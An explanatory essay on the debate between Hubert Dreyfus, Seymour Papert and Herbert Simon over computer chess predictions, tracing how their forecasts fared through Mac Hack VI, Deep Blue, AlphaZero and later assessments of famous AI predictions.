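Papert spent most of his last chapter defending Simon. Dreyfus had accused Simon of hiding the difficulties of computer chess and of publishing a 1962 article that made the world championship seem close. Papert pointed out that the article described a set of rules for finding checkmating combinations, tested on positions from chess books, rather than announcing a working computer program. It mentioned in four places that the rules depended on giving check. Four months later, Simon and his colleagues called the existing programs "mediocre" in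 print, a verdict Dreyfus himself had quoted.

Papert clearly has the better argument on the charge of concealment. Dreyfus repeated the charge in 1972, adding a note that the article's abstract did not mention the forced mates and that its conclusion generalized about expert players. That is a reasonable complaint about emphasis, but it does not show that Simon hid anything. Papert discussed Simon's ten-year forecast in January 1968 without mentioning that it had expired two months earlier.

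### The RAND meeting and the claims for chess machines

Many of Papert's colleagues had been hostile to Dreyfus before the game. Computer scientists discussed his 1965 paper, among other subjects, at a meeting RAND held in November 1966. Dreyfus later complained that RAND had released only an "expurgated" transcript, but even there he found participants calling his paper "sinister", "dishonest" and "hilariously funny". J. C. R. Licklider, a computer scientist then at IBM, tried to defend the paper's recommendation that people and computers should work together. Papert answered, "I protest vehemently against crediting Dreyfus with any good."

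Dreyfus chose these quotations, so they may make the meeting sound more hostile than it was. Papert's response is still hard to excuse. He said Dreyfus's idea of cooperation rested on a misunderstanding and had nothing in common with better versions of the idea, but he called it "unprincipled" for anyone to say they agreed with one of Dreyfus's conclusions.

At the same meeting, Papert defended Simon's chess prediction as a reasonable statement of what researchers considered "a possible goal for the near future". This changed the prediction's meaning, because Simon had made a forecast with a date, and a goal can be reasonable even if nobody reaches it. Papert later accused Dreyfus of doing much the same thing, reinterpreting a bold claim to make it easier to defend.

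Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, went much further. In the October 1968 issue of Science Journal, he wrote that "today machines can play chess at championship level". No evidence from the time supports this. The Spectator's *The brain game* (1968) reports that Mac Hack VI won 27 games at Edinburgh, lost 25 and drew 8, a score of 52 per cent. Its US rating at the end of that year was 1529, more than 650 points below national master level. Few readers would take "championship level" to mean the state amateur championship that the program had entered.

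Alvin Toffler brought the episode to a general audience in *Future Shock* (1970), a bestseller about the pace of technological change. According to Dreyfus, Toffler took him to have said that no computer would ever play even amateur chess, though Dreyfus's sentence was about 1965. Dreyfus had also reported one game in which a ten-year-old beat a computer, and later writers turned that into a general claim too. Wall writes that Dreyfus asserted no program could defeat even a ten-year-old. According to CASTAC, he believed that a computer could not beat a human, "even a child".

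### Dreyfus's answer in 1972

Dreyfus gave his account of the loss in less than a page of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the book that grew out of the RAND paper (pp. 84–85 of the 1992 edition). He admitted that the program had beaten him, called himself "a rank amateur", and described Mac Hack VI as "reasonably competent". In a note, he complained of the "glee" with which people had announced the result, as though it justified the earlier claims about computers. He repeated that his sentence about amateur chess was "simply a correct report of the state of the art".

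The note is a good reply to Toffler because it restores the reference to the coming world championship, but it does not address Papert's question about what Dreyfus wanted readers to infer from the report. In the main text, Dreyfus effectively gave the first of the two answers in Papert's dilemma. He called the program's success limited and compared it with Simon's forecast, saying that the ten years were up and the computer was "at best a class C amateur". The rating was accurate, but it also put the program among average tournament players, a level Dreyfus could not have expected a program to reach soon if the boundary had been near in 1965.

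Dreyfus also claimed some credit for Mac Hack VI. He wrote that AI researchers had finally produced a competent program because he had embarrassed them by exposing the gap between their enthusiasm and their results. The timing makes this possible, since Greenblatt and his colleagues began work in mid-November 1966, almost a year after the RAND paper and only days after the hostile meeting. But Greenblatt said he started because he had seen how badly Kotok's program played, and Minsky, whom Dreyfus had criticized, tried to talk Greenblatt out of it. Dreyfus gave no evidence that his criticism had influenced Greenblatt, so his claim is at best a guess.

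Dreyfus got another part of the sequence wrong. He wrote that Mac Hack VI's success had revived old hopes, and that Papert had then "leaped in" to defend Simon's prediction. But his own note dates Papert's defence to November 7, 1966, before Greenblatt's team had begun work on the program, so Papert could not have been responding to its success.

The account ends with Dreyfus's new claim that the program had improved gradually but seemed to have reached "a point of saturation". He said, without giving a source, that it had lost every tournament game in the previous two years. He also quoted the psychologist and chess master Eliot Hearst, who thought Mac Hack VI's tournament results gave no reason to be more hopeful about computer chess. But Hearst had written this in June 1967, before the program's rating reached 1493.

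The ratings suggest that progress had slowed. Mac Hack VI gained 254 points between February 1967 and the later rating list that year, then only 36 more by the end of 1968. But the early figures were provisional, and new programs often improve quickly while their programmers fix obvious faults. A slowdown in one program is weak evidence about what digital computers can do.

Papert had already listed other reasons why AI projects might stall. He distinguished absolute limits on what any finite machine can do from gaps in theory, too little money or computing power, and too few talented people with time to work on a problem. Any of these could have held back a program that a small group wrote for a single computer. Dreyfus considered only absolute limits, writing that saturation was "just what one would expect" given the limitations of digital computers.

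This was a forecast, made after he lost the game, so the defence that he had only described the programs of 1965 does not apply to it. It was also easier to test than the earlier forecast of a "near" boundary, because Dreyfus now tied the limits of digital computers to a program of known strength. If those limits explained why Mac Hack VI had stopped improving at about class C, other programs on digital computers should have stalled at roughly the same level.

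## How have the predictions on both sides turned out?

Other programs got past class C. Dreyfus reported their progress himself in a new introduction that he wrote for his book in 1979 and kept in the third edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). In July 1976, the Northwestern University program CHESS 4.5 won the class B section of an American tournament with five wins and no losses. In February 1977, it won the Minnesota Open against experts and strong class A players. Class A starts at a rating of 1800, and Mac Hack VI had reached 1529. CHESS 4.5 also ran on a digital computer, so the limits of digital computers could not explain why Mac Hack VI had stopped improving.

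Dreyfus called these results "unexpected" and admitted that they required another look at how people and computers play. He now wrote that the narrowness of chess made a world champion program possible in principle. But he claimed that AI had succeeded in just the areas where his first edition had predicted progress. That is hard to accept for chess, because in 1972 he had written that heuristics in the complex-formal area were bound to run into difficulties eventually, and had counted the failure to produce a chess champion as evidence of trouble.

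A change in numbering makes the claim look better than it is. In 1965, Dreyfus wrote that progress "can evidently be expected in Area III" (p. 82), which then contained checkers. In the book, he renumbered the complex-formal area, which includes chess, from IV to III. A reader comparing the two texts could easily think he had predicted progress in chess in 1965.

### The forecasts of the 1970s

Dreyfus also revised his account of zeroing in, which he now thought inadequate because it left out the thousands of games a master has played or studied. He argued that masters see a position as similar to earlier ones, which draws their attention to its important aspects, such as whether a player's forces are overextended. A program works with features like the balance of material, which it can calculate from the pieces alone. Overextension also depends on the player's long-range plan, because the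 same advanced pieces may be well placed for an attack on the king.

Dreyfus said that chess programs and masters could both look ahead six or seven levels, and he predicted that exponential growth in the number of positions would keep programs from going much further without better heuristics. He also expected that some experts would continue to outperform the best programs in every field where expertise comes from experience.

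People who knew chess much better made similar mistakes. The chess player David Levy wrote in about 1973 that no program was likely to become an International Master before the turn of the century, and he thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* pairs this forecast with a 1979 interview, by which time Levy had changed his mind.

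### Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Kasparov had won their first match the year before. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives two conflicting figures for the machine's speed. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan put it at 200 million positions a second, while Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata put it at 18 billion in three minutes, or 100 million a second.

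Even the lower figure shows why Dreyfus's forecast about look-ahead was wrong. CHESS 4.5 examined about three million positions, so Deep Blue could examine 6,000 times as many. Simon and Munakata estimated that each extra level multiplied Deep Blue's work by only four or five, after alpha-beta pruning and other reductions in the search. A 6,000-fold increase allows five more levels if the factor is five (5⁵ is 3,125) and six if it is four (4⁶ is 4,096), so speed alone could nearly double the look-ahead of 1979.

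The AI researcher Drew McDermott told his students in 1996 that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. He admitted his error within days of the match, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). Simon's revised date was more accurate. He told Stewart (1994), in *OMNI INTERVIEW*, that he had been "off by a factor of four" and that a champion would take 40 years instead of ten, which gives 1997 when counted from 1957.

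| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A digital computer will be world chess champion | November 1967 | Wrong by almost thirty years |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Significant developments in chess need an entirely different sort of computer | No date | Wrong; Deep Blue was a digital computer |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | A player who lets a computer count out alternatives will be formidable | No date | Right |
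| Dreyfus, 1972 | The limits of digital computers explain Mac Hack VI's "saturation" | No date | Wrong by 1976 |
| Levy, about 1973 | No program will become an International Master this century | 2000 | Wrong about playing strength by 1997 |
| Dreyfus, 1979 | Some experts will continue to beat the best programs | No date | Wrong for chess |
| Simon, 1994 | The champion will take 40 years, not ten | 1997 | Right |
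| McDermott, 1996 | Many years before computers challenge the best players | No date | Wrong within about a year |

Simon missed his date whether or not Deep Blue counts as the champion, and counting it is slightly generous to him. In a mailing-list argument that autumn, Crocker (1997) objected in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* that IBM had built the machine specifically to beat Kasparov and that it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds for the championship. The match was not for the title either, although *simon-newell-1958*, an entry in the anonymous online forecast register AGIRecord, states that Deep Blue won the title.

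Dreyfus's forecast about cooperation between people and computers held up much better. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov suggested matches in which each player would use a laptop, and he played the first well-known one in 1998.

### Simon's view of his own record

Simon told Stewart that he had an "alibi" for the computer champion arriving later than he had predicted. He had expected excitement about the field to hugely increase work on computer chess, and it had not. More work might have brought the date forward, but hardly to 1967. By Wall's figure, Mac Hack VI evaluated about ten positions a second, one ten-millionth of the lower estimate for Deep Blue. A champion in 1967 would have had to be almost as selective as a person about which moves it examined, and nobody knew how to write such a program.

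Simon counted his other three forecasts as fulfilled on time, apart from a possible quibble over whether "most" psychological theories had taken the form of programs. For music, he cited the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, both composed with a computer at the University of Illinois. He had played recordings to several professional musicians without identifying the music, and they told him it was aesthetically interesting. But his 1957 forecast set a higher standard, that critics would find "considerable" aesthetic value in computer music. The suite, which dates from 1956–57, also already existed when he made the forecast.

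Simon also softened the mathematical forecast. By 1994 he was calling the "important new" theorem he had predicted in 1957 a "significant" one, and he named no example. In his 1998 email to Rapaport, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. That is too generous, because the clearest forecast came true three decades late and the others held up only under weaker wording.

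Dreyfus gave no source for his report that the chess program lost to a ten-year-old, but Simon, who had helped write the program, also accepted in the interview with Stewart that the game took place. He added only that the child was "a pretty bright one".

### Dreyfus after Deep Blue

The day after the match, Dreyfus discussed it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. He called the result a significant achievement in rapid calculation but denied that it had any bearing on whether computers could become intelligent in the everyday world. He argued that chess has no connection with the rest of human life, so a fast enough computer can win by running through enough possibilities. He also said everybody had known that computers would eventually win.

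Dennett accused Dreyfus of moving the goal posts. He said that thirty years earlier Dreyfus had been sure no machine could ever play chess, and had written this in an earlier edition of his book. Dreyfus replied that he "never said that computers couldn't play chess". He said his sentence about amateur chess described the state of chess programs in 1965, and that he had held from the beginning that a computer could, in principle, play at world champion level.

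Both men overstated their case. Dennett turned Dreyfus's forecast of narrow limits into a claim that no machine could play chess at all. Dreyfus had granted in 1965 that a machine could in principle calculate a finite game to the end. But he had also written that the circularity in defining "danger" would make the limits of a heuristic chess program "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice" (p. 73). He wrote in the summary (p. iii) that only two of his four areas were programmable, and chess belonged to neither.

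Dennett then asked him to name something that Cog, a humanoid robot under development at MIT, could never do. Dreyfus answered that Cog would never understand natural language if its programmers relied on symbolic rules. But he saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons could not be intelligent. The two philosophers published a longer exchange as *Did Deep Blue's Win over Kasparov Prove That Artificial Intelligence Has Succeeded?* (2005).

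### Was Dreyfus right about the methods of the time?

A better defence of Dreyfus is that he saw what was wrong with the chess programs of 1965. In a footnote on page 79, he observed that programs without heuristics had done as well as or better than programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two, including in chess. The later history of computer chess largely supports this. CHESS 4.5 won by examining millions of positions and Deep Blue by examining billions, while Simon's early attempt to imitate how people select moves produced a weak player.

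Dreyfus was also right that masters find their moves differently from machines. He and Simon agreed that a master seldom considers more than about a hundred possibilities. But Dreyfus wrongly expected machines to need the same ability. Deep Blue beat the best player in the world mainly by searching through possible moves, and it had nothing like the marginal awareness of the whole board that Dreyfus had described.

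Simon and Munakata thought speed was only part of the explanation. Deep Blue's speed had only doubled between the two matches, which added less than one level to the depth of its search, yet the grandmasters who watched noticed a qualitative change in its play. Simon and Munakata attributed this change to better chess knowledge, including scoring rules that varied with the type of position. For example, a bishop might count for more with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

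Simon had spent forty years arguing for knowledge and selective search, so this explanation suited him. But if it is correct, it weakens Dreyfus's argument about the circle, because IBM's programmers let the value of a piece depend on its surroundings without defining every consequence, and the program's play was still far from crude.

Dennett went further in an essay ten years later, excerpted in Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007). He argued that Kasparov's brain was itself a massively parallel search engine with excellent ways of pruning unlikely branches. Dennett was assuming what Dreyfus disputed, since Dreyfus had asked how a player notices the promising branches at all.

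Simon answered that question more specifically by describing a Russian psychologist's research on chess players' eye movements. Within five seconds, grandmasters looked at all the important squares and almost none of the others. Simon and his colleagues wrote a small program that started at the biggest piece near the centre, went next to a piece that it attacked or defended, and repeated the step from there. The program soon covered the same important squares. Its rule could easily lead a player to the undefended rook in Dreyfus's 1965 example, although finding the right squares is only the first step in finding a good move.

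Simon and the psychologist William Chase also showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A grandmaster placed about 24 or 25 pieces correctly, and a weekend player six or seven. When the experimenters scattered the same pieces at random, the grandmaster did hardly better than the weekend player. Simon concluded that masters recognize familiar patterns. Dreyfus's 1979 account of chess skill also relied on players' experience of earlier games. By then the two men disagreed mainly about whether a program could recognize such patterns from the positions of the pieces.

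### Neural networks and the change of target

Neural networks have since learned to recognize promising chess moves. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training changes until the program gives good answers. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules, and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero still searched, but it examined only about a thousandth as many positions a second as Stockfish, because its network directed the search toward promising moves. This is fairly close to what Dreyfus meant by zeroing in before counting out.

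For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on ten million games, using the chess engine Stockfish's scores for the positions and moves. The network played without looking ahead and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Its training still depended on search, because Stockfish had looked ahead to produce the scores. But the network judged new positions from the pieces on the board, which Dreyfus had thought insufficient in 1979.

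These programs contradict what Dreyfus wrote in 1965 more clearly than what he wrote later. In 1965, he argued that digital computers were limited and placed his long-term hopes in "non-digital automata" (p. 85). By 1992, he was criticizing what the philosopher John Haugeland called "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the attempt to produce intelligence from facts and rules. He explicitly excluded neural networks, even when they ran on ordinary computers. He added that nobody had proved the older approach impossible, though he saw no reason to think it could ever succeed.

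Dreyfus had already made the disclaimer about proof in 1965, when he asked readers to judge by results instead of demanding a proof of impossibility (pp. 85–86). The exemption for neural networks was new. The 1965 limit applies to simulated networks because they are programs on a digital computer, but the 1992 limit exempts them.

Dreyfus also did not predict that neural networks would succeed. In the 1992 preface, he asked whether their early results would generalize any better than those of the 1960s. He discussed Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which learned from the results of its games and, with some hand-made features added, came very close to grandmaster level. Dreyfus suggested that this might only show that accurate generalization was not essential in backgammon. In another note, he explained how a program could learn chess in the same way, from wins, draws and losses alone.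 AlphaZero did much the same 25 years later, but Dreyfus did not predict how well such a program would play.

Computers have since succeeded at the other activities that Dreyfus grouped with chess in 1965. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the result that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Dreyfus had expected significant developments in this kind of mathematics, which has no general decision procedure, to require a different sort of computer.

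### How Armstrong and colleagues judged the 1965 paper

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) assessed Dreyfus's 1965 paper alongside four other well-known predictions. They classified it as a statement about problems in the field, supported by philosophical argument, non-expert judgement and the "outside view" (inferring how a project will go from the record of similar ones). They also asked whether he was an expert, whether his claims were testable, and whether they had proved correct.

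They judged him an intelligent outsider who was often right for the right reasons. He had noticed that early success in AI repeatedly led to lofty claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he had understood that ambiguity and context would cause computers trouble. They thought his main fault was overconfidence. He had suggested that AI was near a boundary and would need non-digital machines to go further, yet by the time of their review, digital computers could beat anyone at chess, produce understandable translations of most texts and win the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He later denied having predicted a limit to progress, but they disregarded his denials because his 1965 paper strongly suggested one.

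Two of these judgements are doubtful. One is that Dreyfus correctly predicted that decent chess programs were a long way off, but Mac Hack VI won a tournament game less than a year and a half after his paper appeared. The other is that nothing in his background suggested expertise in theories of mind. But Dreyfus traced his doubts about AI to his study of the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who wrote at length about perception and skilled action.

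Readers of the case study argued over how much credit Dreyfus deserved. One called him a professional naysayer and compared him to a rule that always gives the same answer. If 75 of 100 cases belong to class A, someone who always answers "A" will be right 75 times without examining any of them. A defender of the study replied that Dreyfus had given detailed reasons that turned out to be correct, such as the difference between human and computer play. The critic still objected that one success, however well argued, cannot show that a method of prediction works.

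The chess record does not support either side very well. Dreyfus did expect a person and a computer to play strongly together. He correctly rejected Simon's ten-year date, as Bellman had before him, but his other negative predictions about chess were usually wrong. His detailed reasons did not prevent these errors, because an accurate description of human players was little help in predicting what a faster computer could do.

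### What later writers made Dreyfus say

The wording of the 1965 paper still matters in arguments over when AI will match human abilities. In one online exchange, a writer cited the paper as arguing that the techniques of its day were insufficient for general intelligence. A critic objected that Dreyfus had set limits for digital computers themselves, and quoted his sentence about computers "of an entirely different sort". The critic was right about that sentence, which concerns the machine as well as its programs. But the critic also accused Dreyfus of predicting that clever search on faster machines could not produce a chess champion. Dreyfus had expected the limit to be close, but left the question of how far such machines could go to experiment.

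The story of the ten-year-old has changed much more. Dreyfus's actual statement was about a game that had already taken place, so no later game could refute it. In the versions told by Wall and CASTAC, he thought no program could beat a child. The 1967 game directly refutes that claim, since a program that beats an adult can presumably beat some children too.

Simon had more reason than most to use the stronger version, because the program that lost to the child was partly his. But when he told the story to Stewart in 1994, he said only that Dreyfus had seemed pleased about the child's win and had then lost to Greenblatt's machine. He got the order slightly wrong, placing the remark in Dreyfus's book, which came out about five years after the game, instead of in the RAND paper, which came out before the game.
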